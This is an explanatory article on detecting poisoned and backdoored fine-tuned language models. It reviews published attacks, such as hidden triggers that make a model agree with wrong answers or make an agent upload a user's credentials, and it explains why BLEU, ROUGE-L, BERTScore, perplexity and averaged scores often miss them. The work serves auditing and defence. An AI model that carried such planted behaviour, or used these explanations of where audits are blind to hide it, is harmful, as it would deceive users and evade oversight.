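# Detecting a poisoned fine-tuned language model: what BLEU, factual-error counts, output length and targeted probing reveal

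## How fine-tuning can corrupt a model, and what an auditor can examine

Developers first pre-train a general language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a fairly small set of examples, usually to fit it for a particular job, such as following instructions, writing in a house style or handling the documents of one trade. Poisoning means placing harmful examples in the training data so that the model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. A poisoned model can still write fluent, plausible text, so whoever receives the model may have little reason to suspect anything.

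Auditors can check a finished model in two broad ways. They can score its answers to a fixed set of prompts, for instance by BLEU (which counts the short word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text), number of factual errors or word count. They can also probe for a particular planted behavior. How well either approach works depends on the kind of damage and on what the auditor can access.

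### How poisoned examples reach the training data

Instruction fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of an instruction, such as a request to summarize an article, and the response the developer wants. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens of that response more probable after the instruction. If the response in a pair is wrong, training makes the wrong response more probable in the same way. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. These matrices are saved in a compact file, called an adapter, that anyone can publish, download and combine with the original model.

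An attacker can poison fine-tuning data by contributing to public datasets. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that academic collections of instruction data invite submissions from anyone, and that companies gather prompts from their own users. They also built poisoned examples in which every response was correct, so a person checking the labels would find nothing to reject. Contractors paid to write examples could also insert poisoned ones, although Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less.

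Outsourced training gives an attacker far more control. When an organization downloads a model that someone else has fine-tuned, the publisher has chosen all of the data and the training recipe. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues observe in *SilentCall* (2026) that users often select such models on their reported benchmark scores.

User feedback gives an attacker the least control, but it requires no special access. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only write prompts and click "upvote" or "downvote". The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and say either that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle or that no such species exists. The attacker upvotes the false claim that wags exist whenever it appears. If the developer later trains on those ratings, the model becomes more likely to make that claim.

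### What corruption does to the output

Suppose a museum fine-tunes a model to answer visitors' questions. If the model's quality declined broadly, the damage would show in all its answers. Asked when the museum opens, for example, it might ramble, repeat itself and give two different times. For this kind of damage, it is natural to measure the share of bad data, and *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) treats the decline in overall quality as a function of the poison rate. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has good reason to avoid such damage.

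A poisoned model can state false facts in fluent prose. For example, it might say that a building's east wing opened in 1931, when the true year is 1913. Published cases can be more drastic. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes an experiment in which 10 percent of a news summarizer's training data was contaminated with examples of inverted sentiment. The model then wrote a grammatical summary that described a report of an earthquake that had killed at least 47 people as one of "positive developments".

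Planted names and opinions need not be false. For example, the museum's assistant might recommend the same café whenever it is asked where to eat nearby. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) distinguish three versions of this attack in *Localize-and-Detect*: every poisoned response contains the same name, the same full sentence, or some member of a chosen category. The category version is harder for an auditor to detect because no single string has to recur.

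Corruption may also change only the length of a model's answers. For example, the museum's assistant might answer a question about the price of a ticket with four accurate paragraphs, and the museum would pay for every token. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), a phrase planted in the prompt made summaries 6.2 to 7.3 times as long on one dataset, but only 1.6 to 2.3 times as long on another.

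Any of this damage can be conditional. It can depend on a trigger, which is a word, phrase or subject in the prompt that switches the behavior on. For example, the assistant might answer accurately until a question mentions the "harbor tour" and then insist that the museum has closed. The damage can also be confined to a target task, with no special word needed. The assistant might behave well except when a visitor asks for a children's rhyme, when it always praises one brand of chocolate.

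*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a simple example in which researchers train a model to name the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests Quito. In a fraction of the training examples, they add the phrase "Quartz ledger:" at the start and train the model to agree with the user instead. Ordinary use doesn't reveal the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it.

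Researchers usually measure such an attack by its attack success rate, the share of answers that show the planted behavior when prompts contain the trigger or belong to the target task. If 93 of 100 triggered prompts lead the model to agree with the wrong capital, the rate is 93 percent. Researchers normally report it beside clean accuracy, the share of ordinary prompts that the model handles properly. A stealthy attack does not change clean accuracy, which was about 88 percent for the capital-city models. Experimenters can compute an attack success rate because they planted the behavior themselves, but an outside auditor cannot, because they don't know which prompts to use or which behavior to look for.

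### How many poisoned examples it takes

Much of the earlier work measured poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues argue that the absolute number of poisoned documents matters more. They pre-trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 documents pairing a trigger with gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents. It worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents amounted to 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

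Their fine-tuning experiments followed the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch into German on a trigger, with a success rate above 80 percent, after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The curve that Souly and colleagues fitted to these runs has the form

$$\text{attack success rate} = (2/n)^{c^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset, $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples and $c$ a constant of roughly 0.9. Fixing the success rate at 80 percent and solving for $\beta$ shows how little the clean data counts: a hundredfold larger dataset raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about a sixth. They caution that other formulas could fit as well. The number also depends on the training settings, since changing the learning rate alone moved it between 20 and 90.

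Other fine-tuning results fall in a similar range. Wan and colleagues needed as few as 100 examples to make a model treat texts that mention a chosen phrase as positive. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues mixed 25 to 100 politically slanted examples into sets of 5,000. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, fine-tuned on these sets, scored near the maximum for bias. In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), an attack that plants recommendations succeeded about 61 percent of the time with 10 poisoned examples and 96 percent with 200, while the quality of ordinary answers held steady.

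The number of poisoned examples needed varies between attacks. Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned a model that runs commands on a user's computer, training it to add a command that uploads the user's credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year. Across 161 training runs, no attack with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90 percent success rate, their threshold for a working attack. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. But the number needed was about ten times what GPT-3.5-turbo had needed for German, perhaps because the behavior is more elaborate. The models and training methods also differed, so the cause is unclear.

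An attack's measured success also depends on how the experimenter tests for it. Hillel and colleagues poisoned preference tuning, a form of fine-tuning that uses ratings. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones, their model picked a false financial headline in 73 percent of multiple-choice tests, up from 34 percent before the attack. However, false claims about invented animals and about the markets did not carry over into answers to open-ended questions at ordinary doses of poisoned ratings. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, they appeared in only 16 percent of those answers.

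Later training can also weaken an attack. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that when poison made up 0.01 percent or less of the pre-training data, the trigger worked on at most 1.4 percent of prompts after the later training stages. Those runs used a single random seed, so the figure is rough.

Adding clean data to a poisoned training set doesn't always protect a model, and can even make the poison take effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told one model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model fine-tuned on those lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, it answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael. They suggest that the poisoned lists alone don't show whether the German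 is tied to the task or to the name, and that the clean lists supply the contrast. The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

### What an auditor may have

| The auditor has | What this allows | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Scoring, reading and counting outputs; trying new prompts | Any user |
| Token probabilities | Measuring shifts in likely wording before a bad answer appears | Some paying customers; anyone who runs the model |
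| Weights | Reading internal states; sampling under any setting | Anyone who can download the model |
| Training data | Looking for the poisoned examples themselves | The developer, sometimes a contractor |
| The base model | Measuring what the fine-tuning as a whole changed | Anyone, if the base model is public |
| A matched clean model | Measuring what the poisoned examples changed | Experimenters; possibly a site that hosts models |

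An auditor may have one of these without the others. Sun and colleagues, for example, assume an auditor who can query both the fine-tuned model and its base model for token probabilities but has no weights, training data or clean model. The first stage of their method ranks tasks by how much the two models differ on them, and the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position were enough for this.

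Access to the training data sometimes puts an auditor in the strongest position, but it doesn't always reveal poisoning. Wan and colleagues could remove many poisoned examples by flagging those on which the model's error was unusually high, though this also removed a moderate amount of good data. But an auditor could read every number list in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues without finding a word of German. Training a test model on the suspicious lists alone would also have made them look harmless.

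### The base model and the matched clean model

The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under audit. Comparing the suspect model with it captures all the changes from fine-tuning, including new skills, a new style, forgotten abilities and the effect of any poison. A matched clean model is fine-tuned in the same way on the same data, but with the poisoned examples left out or replaced by truthful ones. Comparing the suspect model with this one isolates the effect of the poison as far as possible.

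Comparing a poisoned model with its base model can give the opposite result from comparing it with a model fine-tuned without poison. Souly and colleagues tested all three on 100 questions from ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test. The base model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, got 95 percent right, the poisoned model 75 percent, and the model fine-tuned without poison only 50 percent. They attribute part of the decline to the fine-tuned models' trouble answering with a letter, since the training data contained no multiple-choice questions.

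A matched clean model is hard to obtain outside an experiment, because whoever builds it must know which examples to remove, and an auditor who knows that has already found the poison. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest that sites that host models could train a clean reference if they have the suspect model's training recipe.

Deleting poisoned examples, rather than replacing them with truthful ones, can distort the comparison. If every example of a target task was poisoned, deletion leaves the clean model with no fine-tuning examples of that task, which will account for some of the difference between the two models. A single pair of models is also weak evidence because results vary by chance. Four runs by Pallakonda and colleagues used the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples and ended with nearly equal training losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent.

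### Changed, worse or poisoned

An auditor needs to ask separately whether the model has changed, whether it has become worse, and whether someone poisoned it. Change is the easiest to establish but the least informative, because harmless fine-tuning also changes a model. Sun and colleagues therefore treat a large shift in token probabilities only as a reason to look closer, and then search for content that recurs in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appears in the base model's.

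Poisoning can make a model better by one measure and worse by another. In the smaller of the two models that Pallakonda and colleagues tested, the base version issued the command the user wanted in 57 percent of ordinary conversations, and the poisoned version did so in 88 percent. The poisoned version also tried to upload the user's credentials in 99.6 percent of the conversations that contained the trigger.

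Whether a model was poisoned depends on how it came to behave as it does. Bowen and colleagues include a case with no attacker. A company fine-tunes a model to edit news articles and intends the training set to be politically balanced, but collects too many articles from one side. The model still picks up the slant. Its answers could look just like those of a model that a partisan had poisoned on purpose, so an auditor needs evidence about where the data came from to tell the two apart. A fall in BLEU is even weaker evidence of poisoning, because it shows only that the answers now share less wording with the reference texts. The cause may be damage, a new style or longer sentences.

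## What the scores can register: formulas and sampling

BLEU measures how much wording a model's output shares with a reference text, and its formula determines how much a given kind of damage changes the score. An auditor's ability to detect that change depends on the number and choice of test prompts and on how much clean models differ from one another. The auditor can work out much of this with simple arithmetic before running a model.

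### How BLEU works

Papineni, Roukos, Ward and Zhu introduced BLEU in 2002 to score machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, such as the 3-gram "twice a day". For each n from 1 to 4, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. BLEU clips the count, so each n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, the answer "the the the the the" would have a perfect 1-gram precision against any reference containing "the". If the reference contains "the" twice, clipping reduces the precision to 2/5.

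BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty (BP):

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1 - r/c}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the number of words in the answers and $r$ the number in the references. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. Without the penalty, a model could reach a high precision by writing only the few words most likely to match. Answers that are 10 percent shorter than the references lose about a tenth of their score. The formula has no separate penalty for long answers, but extra words lower the precisions.

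Longer n-grams account for most of the difference between systems. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, compared systems that translated the same 30,000 sentences into English from different languages. The Spanish system matched 62.6 percent of single words and the Finnish system 56.1 percent, a modest gap. For 4-grams, the figures were 14.7 and 7.8 percent, and the BLEU scores were 28.9 and 20.2. A model can therefore choose nearly all the right words and still lose many points for ordering them differently from the reference.

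For a whole test set, the software adds up the matches across all the answers before computing the precisions, so the result is not the average of the scores for single answers. Koehn advises against using BLEU on single sentences because the 4-gram precision is often zero, but single sentences make the arithmetic easy to follow.

### A tenfold overdose and a safe paraphrase

If the reference is "The patient should take 5 mg of the drug twice a day with food" and a poisoned model writes the same sentence with 50 in place of 5, one of the 14 words is wrong. That word belongs to two of the 13 2-grams, three of the 12 3-grams and four of the 11 4-grams, so the precisions for 1-grams to 4-grams are 13/14, 11/13, 9/12 and 7/11. Their product is 0.375, and its fourth root is 0.783. The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty and BLEU is about 78.

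Suppose a clean model writes "Give the patient 5 mg with meals, morning and evening." A nurse could follow this safely. If we ignore capitals and punctuation, the sentence shares five of its ten words with the reference and two of its nine 2-grams ("the patient" and "5 mg"), but no 3-grams. A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, so this safe answer scores 0.

Developers often avoid such zeros by smoothing, which means adding a small amount to the counts. NLTK, a widely used Python library, leaves smoothing off unless the user chooses a method. One method adds 1 to the top and bottom of each fraction for the 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams. This raises the paraphrase's score to about 14, still far below the overdose's score.

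BLEU depends on where a changed word falls in the sentence, regardless of the danger the change poses to the patient. In the same sentence, replacing "drug" with "medicine" is harmless, but it breaks as many n-grams as replacing 5 with 50, so it also scores 78. Replacing "food" with "wine" scores 92, because the last word of a sentence belongs to only one n-gram of each length.

Planting a falsehood often takes only one wrong number, name or "not", while clean fine-tuning can change the phrasing of every answer. An auditor who ranks answers by BLEU may therefore rank the harmless ones lowest.

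### ROUGE-L, BERTScore and perplexity

ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, proposed it for judging summaries. It rests on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, whether or not the words stand side by side. With $m$ words in the reference and $n$ in the answer,

$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

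where $\beta$ sets how much weight recall ($R$) gets relative to precision ($P$). With $\beta = 1$, the overdose has 13 matching words out of 14 and scores 93. The paraphrase has five ("the", "patient", "5", "mg", "with") and scores 42. That is kinder to the paraphrase than BLEU is, but the order is still the wrong way round.

| Answer | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mg instead of 5 mg | 78 | 93 |
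| "medicine" instead of "drug" | 78 | 93 |
| "with wine" instead of "with food" | 92 | 93 |
| The safe paraphrase | 0 | 42 |
| The reference sentence, then 42 unrelated words | 23 | 40 |

The last row shows that both scores can fall sharply when a model pads a correct answer. But Lin notes that a series of summarization contests used a $\beta$ so high that only recall mattered, and with that setting the padded answer would score 100. An auditor looking for longer answers needs to know which version of ROUGE-L the software computes.

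ROUGE-L is only slightly sensitive to who did what to whom, through word order. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The sentence "the gunman kill police" reverses the event and still scores 0.5. "The gunman police killed" also scores 0.5, because the formula counts either "the gunman" or "police killed" but not both.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced exact matching with a comparison of meanings. The language model BERT turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it. Tokens used in similar ways tend to have similar vectors. The score pairs each token with its closest counterpart in the other text:

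$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i}\, s_{ij}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\, s_{ij}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of tokens in the reference and the answer, and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of reference token $i$ and answer token $j$. Comparing vectors helps with paraphrases. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", and *BERTScore* offers the metric as a way to avoid such mistakes.

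It does much less for the dosage sentence. Thirteen of the 14 words still have near-perfect matches, so the score could not fall much below 93 even if the vectors for 5 and 50 had nothing in common. Those vectors are probably similar, since both numbers come before "mg".

*Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes two optional adjustments to BERTScore. One gives more weight to rare words, which could make a planted name count for more. The other rescales the score by a baseline $b$, so that $P$ becomes $(P-b)/(1-b)$. If $b$ is 0.8, a raw precision of 0.95 becomes 0.75, and a raw fall of 0.01 becomes a fall of 0.05. Both falls reflect the same change in output, so readers need to know which scale a report uses to judge the size of a drop.

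Perplexity needs no reference text. A language model reads the answer and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. For an answer of $T$ tokens with probabilities $u_1, u_2, \ldots, u_T$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{u_1 \, u_2 \cdots u_T}\right)^{1/T}$$

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Researchers read a low value as a sign of fluency. A false statement raises perplexity only if the scoring model assigns it a lower probability than the true one. If the model assigns "50" a tenth of the probability of "5" and everything else stays the same, writing "50" instead of "5" raises the perplexity of a 14-token sentence by 18 percent, but that of a 300-token answer by less than 1 percent.

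Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good grammar either. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, report a poisoned GPT-2 whose perplexity fell from 5.85 to 5.17 while its grammar errors rose from 4.23 to 7.40 per answer. Perplexity also depends on which model computes it. If an auditor uses the suspect model to score its own answers, the planted sentences will tend to look fluent, because training made them probable.

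### Agreement with human judgment

These examples show what can go wrong with an overlap score, but not how often it does. To find out, researchers score many systems or texts with BLEU, ask people to rate the same output, and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relationship, and a negative value means that BLEU tends to rise as the human ratings fall.

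Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, gathered 284 such correlations from 34 papers. He borrowed his scale from medicine, where researchers ask whether a convenient measurement, such as viral load, can stand in for a patient's health. He called correlations of 0.85 or more high, 0.70 to 0.85 medium, and 0 to 0.70 low. Most correlations were medium or high when researchers compared whole translation systems, but they were poor for single translated texts and for systems that generate other kinds of text.

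Even within translation, the agreement varied widely. Reiter lists results from ten annual competitions, all on news text translated between English and German. The correlation reached 0.90 for German to English in 2013 and was −0.43 for English to German in 2009. Only one of the 34 papers compared the BLEU scores of whole systems with how well people performed a task using the text, and all of its correlations were low or negative.

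Reiter concluded that BLEU suits its original purpose, a quick check during the development of translation systems. An auditor of a fine-tuned assistant is usually checking a model that answers questions or writes summaries, and the damage may be confined to a few answers. Reiter's review gives little support for using BLEU on tasks other than translation or for judging individual outputs.

Reiter searched for papers in June 2017, so his figures come from systems older than today's language models. He also suspected that BLEU favors some technologies over others, which makes it risky to apply his figures to newer models. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems and found that it agreed with human judgments more closely than existing metrics did. But a good correlation across hundreds of systems is weak evidence that a metric can distinguish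 two versions of one model that differ on a few answers.

### How averages dilute the damage

A metric-based audit measures changes in a model's average scores on a fixed set of prompts. If poisoning affects a share $q$ of the prompts and lowers the score on each by $d$ points, the average falls by $q \times d$. A 20-point loss on 1 percent of prompts lowers the average by 0.2 points. Even if every affected answer fell from 100 to 0, the average would fall by only one point.

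The dosage sentence gives nearly the same result when BLEU pools its counts over the test set. Suppose a model gives 100 answers of this length, copying the reference word for word in 99 and changing only 5 to 50 in the other. The pooled precisions are 1399/1400, 1298/1300, 1197/1200 and 1096/1100, and BLEU is 99.8, which an auditor would take as the score of an excellent model.

A small improvement in the other answers can hide the loss entirely. If fine-tuning brings the other 99 percent of answers 0.3 points closer to the references, the auditor would see the average rise by about 0.1 despite the 20-point loss.

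Scoring each kind of request separately avoids the dilution if one group matches the target task. If all the dosage questions are in one group, a 20-point loss appears in full in that group's score. But a group that makes up 1 percent of a 300-prompt test contains only three prompts, too few for a stable average. Testing many groups also makes a false alarm more likely. With 30 independent groups and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is about 79 percent.

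Looking at the lowest scores instead of the average has a different drawback, since the lowest scores may belong to safe paraphrases.

### How many prompts it takes to see a behavior once

An auditor can also read or check the answers one by one, in which case a single bad answer may be enough to start an investigation. If the planted behavior appears on a share $p$ of the prompts from which the auditor draws at random, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ prompts is

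$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Each prompt fails to elicit the behavior with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1 percent and $n$ is 300, the behavior has about a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once. A 20-point loss on each affected output would be expected to lower the average over the same 300 prompts by only 0.2 points, so averaging hides evidence that the test set probably contains.

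| Share of prompts showing the behavior | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

The formula assumes that the auditor recognizes the behavior. If a checker notices only half of the wrong doses, the effective $p$ is 0.5 percent and the chance of finding at least one falls to 78 percent. A single wrong dose might also be an ordinary mistake. A checker who notices every wrong dose has about a 58 percent chance of finding at least three among 300 answers, which is enough to suggest a pattern.

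It also assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 300 prompts consist of ten similar questions about each of 30 documents, and the behavior depends on the document, the auditor has made closer to 30 independent draws. The chance of seeing the behavior at least once is then about 26 percent.

For a conditional attack, $p$ is the share of test prompts that contain the trigger or belong to the target task, multiplied by the attack success rate on those prompts. Suppose one test question in 500 mentions the museum's harbor tour, and the planted lie appears in 93 percent of the answers to such questions. Then $p$ is 0.186 percent, and 300 prompts give a 43 percent chance of seeing the lie at least once. More prompts of the same kind would raise that chance.

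If no test prompt contains the trigger, and the behavior never appears without it, then $p$ is zero and the formula gives $1 - 1^n = 0$ for every $n$. With a trigger like "Quartz ledger:", which nobody would type by chance, 10 million ordinary questions would be no more likely to reveal the behavior than ten. Finding no bad answers in 300 prompts therefore supports the claim that fewer than roughly 1 percent of similar prompts produce the behavior, but it isn't evidence about kinds of prompts the test left out.

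### Telling a difference from noise

Test sets vary a good deal in difficulty. When Koehn cut his 30,000 sentences into 100 blocks of 300 consecutive sentences, the Spanish system's BLEU score ranged from 21 to 37, because neighboring sentences tend to share a topic and a style. When he built each set of 300 from sentences spread across the whole collection, the same system scored between 27 and 31.

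A standard formula gives the margin of error for an average of separate scores. If judges accept 30 of 100 answers, for example, the 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 21 to 39 percent. BLEU isn't an average of separate scores, so Koehn used bootstrap resampling. The auditor draws 300 sentences at random from the 300 in the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, so some sentences repeat and others are left out. They compute BLEU on the drawn sentences and repeat the process 1,000 times. Dropping the 25 highest and 25 lowest scores leaves a 95 percent interval. The interval for one of Koehn's test sets ran from 26.5 to 30.7. The score from the full collection fell within 97 of 100 such intervals.

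To compare two models, the auditor needs the paired version:

1. Run both models on the same prompts.
2. Draw a new set of the same size from those prompts, with replacement.
3. Score both models on that set and record the difference.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and drop the 25 highest and the 25 lowest differences.

If the remaining interval excludes zero, the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the difference. Pairing helps because a hard prompt tends to lower both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that shared effect. Koehn used a slightly simpler rule, declaring one system better when it won on at least 95 percent of the resampled sets. He then counted how often he reached that conclusion with test sets of various sizes. The true gaps in this table come from all 30,000 sentences.

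| True BLEU gap | 100 sentences | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% (2% wrong) | 12% (1% wrong) | 10% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 33% (1% wrong) | 60% | 84% | 100% |
| 2.0 | 31% | 65% | 96% | 100% |
| 4.3 | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

"Wrong" means the test ranked the worse system above the better one. The last column rests on only ten test sets, so 30 percent is three out of ten. Koehn cautions that the figures depend on how similar the two systems are. Still, they make the 0.2-point shift from diluted poisoning look hard to detect. Two separately fine-tuned models will word most of their answers differently, and those harmless differences outweigh the few caused by poisoning.

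A rough calculation gives a similar result for scores that do average over prompts, such as ROUGE-L. Suppose the difference between two models on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 15 points. It would then take about 21,600 prompts to shrink the 95 percent margin of error to 0.2 points, and even with that many, a test would miss a true shift of 0.2 points half the time.

Version 2.0 of the scoring tool SacreBLEU includes two resampling tests, the bootstrap and approximate randomization, according to *Statistical significance testing* (2020), a blog post on evaluating translation. Approximate randomization repeatedly swaps the two models' answers at random to see how large a gap chance alone produces. The post still advises readers not to rely too heavily on such tests, and recommends looking for gains larger than the standard deviation or, ideally, asking people to judge the output.

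Resampling prompts doesn't capture the variation that comes from training. A number called the seed, set before fine-tuning starts, determines the random choices, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of some weights. Training runs with the same data, settings and base model but different seeds will produce different models with different scores. Pallakonda and colleagues found a spread in attack success rates, which shows that poisoned runs vary too.

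Suppose that a suspect model has a BLEU score of 40.5 and a matched clean model scores 41.3. The paired bootstrap gives an interval of 0.1 to 1.5 for the gap, so the two models differ on prompts of this kind. The auditor then trains four more clean models with new seeds, and the five clean scores are 41.3, 42.0, 40.5, 41.7 and 41.0. One clean model has the same score as the suspect. The five scores have an average of 41.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.6. Allowing for the small number of runs, the 95 percent prediction interval for one more clean model is 41.3 plus or minus 1.8 points. The suspect would have to score below 39.5 to stand out, a drop nine times as large as the 0.2 points from diluted poisoning.

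Adding prompts would narrow the bootstrap interval and make the auditor more confident that the two models differ, but it would not change the spread between seeds. Measuring that spread requires several matched clean models, and even one is hard to obtain.

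## Experiments with BLEU, fluency scores and general benchmarks

By simple arithmetic, damage to a small share of answers should barely change a model's average scores. Experimenters can test this by poisoning a model and comparing its scores with those of a clean one. In January 2026, Dong and colleagues published an unusually broad comparison of this kind, measuring word overlap, fluency, errors and length for the same five pairs of models.

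### Overlap, fluency and errors in five poisoned models

Dong and colleagues studied a system in which ten participants each trained a LoRA adapter on private data and a server averaged the results into one shared model. Two participants submitted matrices that looked ordinary separately but corrupted the model when the server multiplied them together.

The training data came from Dolly, a public collection of 15,000 pairs of instructions and responses, with a tenth kept for testing. The models were Meta's LLaMA in three sizes, ChatGLM-6B and the much smaller GPT-2. Each model also went through the same training without the attack, to provide a clean version for comparison.

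Each cell in this table gives the clean model's result followed by the poisoned model's. BLEU and BERTScore are on a scale of 0 to 100. The counts in the last column are calculated on the assumption that all 1,500 test prompts were scored.

| Model | BLEU | BERTScore | Perplexity | Grammar errors per answer | Answers with malicious content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 80 → 71 | 84 → 81 | 14.9 → 30.4 | 5.1 → 5.1 | 1.4% → 6.6% (about 21 → 98) |
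| LLaMA-13B | 77 → 83 | 75 → 88 | 21.6 → 33.7 | 4.9 → 4.0 | 0.4% → 3.7% (about 6 → 55) |
| LLaMA-33B | 81 → 81 | 84 → 82 | 18.0 → 38.0 | 5.1 → 5.3 | 3.1% → 5.1% (about 47 → 77) |
| ChatGLM-6B | 76 → 57 | 92 → 72 | 21.3 → 70.1 | 3.9 → 13.3 | 0.3% → 5.6% (about 5 → 84) |
| GPT-2 | 69 → 66 | 71 → 66 | 5.9 → 5.2 | 4.2 → 7.4 | 0% → 0.7% (0 → about 10) |

Malicious answers became more common in all five models, but BLEU fell in only three. An auditor who investigated any fall of 5 points or more would have caught LLaMA-7B and ChatGLM-6B and passed the rest. LLaMA-13B would have appeared to improve, because its BLEU score rose by 6 points and its BERTScore by 13, even though malicious answers became about nine times as common.

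The drop in BLEU was also a poor guide to the amount of malicious content. Malicious content rose by a little over 5 percentage points in both LLaMA-7B and ChatGLM-6B, but LLaMA-7B lost 9 BLEU points and ChatGLM-6B lost 19. ChatGLM-6B's grammar errors more than tripled, so much of its extra loss probably came from a general decline in its writing.

Perplexity was a more consistent sign of poisoning than BLEU. It rose by 56 to 229 percent in four of the five models, including the two larger LLaMA models, whose BLEU scores did not fall. In the fifth, GPT-2, perplexity fell and so did not reveal the attack. The increases in the other models also weaken the claim by Dong and colleagues that the attack preserves fluency.

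Semantic similarity was even less sensitive to poisoning than BLEU. This measure is the cosine similarity between a vector for the whole answer and one for the whole reference. It stayed at 0.92 for LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, rose for LLaMA-33B and GPT-2, and fell only for ChatGLM-6B, from 0.92 to 0.87.

Vocabulary variety was the one measure of text quality that worsened in all five pairs, but for LLaMA-13B it fell by only 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1.

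Dong and colleagues report one score per model, so a gap of 3 BLEU points could be ordinary variation between training runs. The clean models' scores of 69 to 81 are also surprisingly high for open-ended instructions, because BLEU normally reaches that level only when answers repeat long stretches of the reference word for word.

### What the headline percentages count

Dong and colleagues summarize their results as a fall in BLEU of up to 14.5 percent, a rise of over 800 percent in factual and grammatical errors, and 92.6 percent retention of long answers. All three figures are misleading summaries of the tables behind them.

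The headline BLEU figure matches a fall from 83 to 71, which the paper's introduction attributes to LLaMA-13B. But in the results table, the poisoned LLaMA-13B scores 83 and the poisoned LLaMA-7B scores 71, so the figure seems to come from comparing two poisoned models. The largest fall between a clean model and its poisoned counterpart is 25 percent, for ChatGLM-6B.

The error figure comes from LLaMA-7B's answers about geography and engineering. The share that Dong and colleagues classed as deviating rose from 0.81 to 7.56 percent, an increase of 833 percent. They call these factual errors but don't describe checking any answers against known facts. No model's grammar errors rose nearly that much; the largest increase was 240 percent, for ChatGLM-6B.

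The paper gives no raw counts for the topics, but we can estimate them roughly. LLaMA-7B's rates for the five topics average close to its overall rate of malicious answers, which suggests that each rate is a share of the answers on that topic. If the 1,500 test prompts were divided equally, each topic would have 300, and the number of deviating answers would have risen from about 2 to about 23.

That is a substantial increase, but the percentage depends heavily on the small starting number. If the clean model had given one deviating answer, the poisoned model's 23 would be a rise of 2,200 percent. If it had given three, the rise would be 667 percent. Similarly, the 568 percent increase reported for LLaMA-13B's answers to questions that call for opinions was a rise from 0.62 to 4.14 percent.

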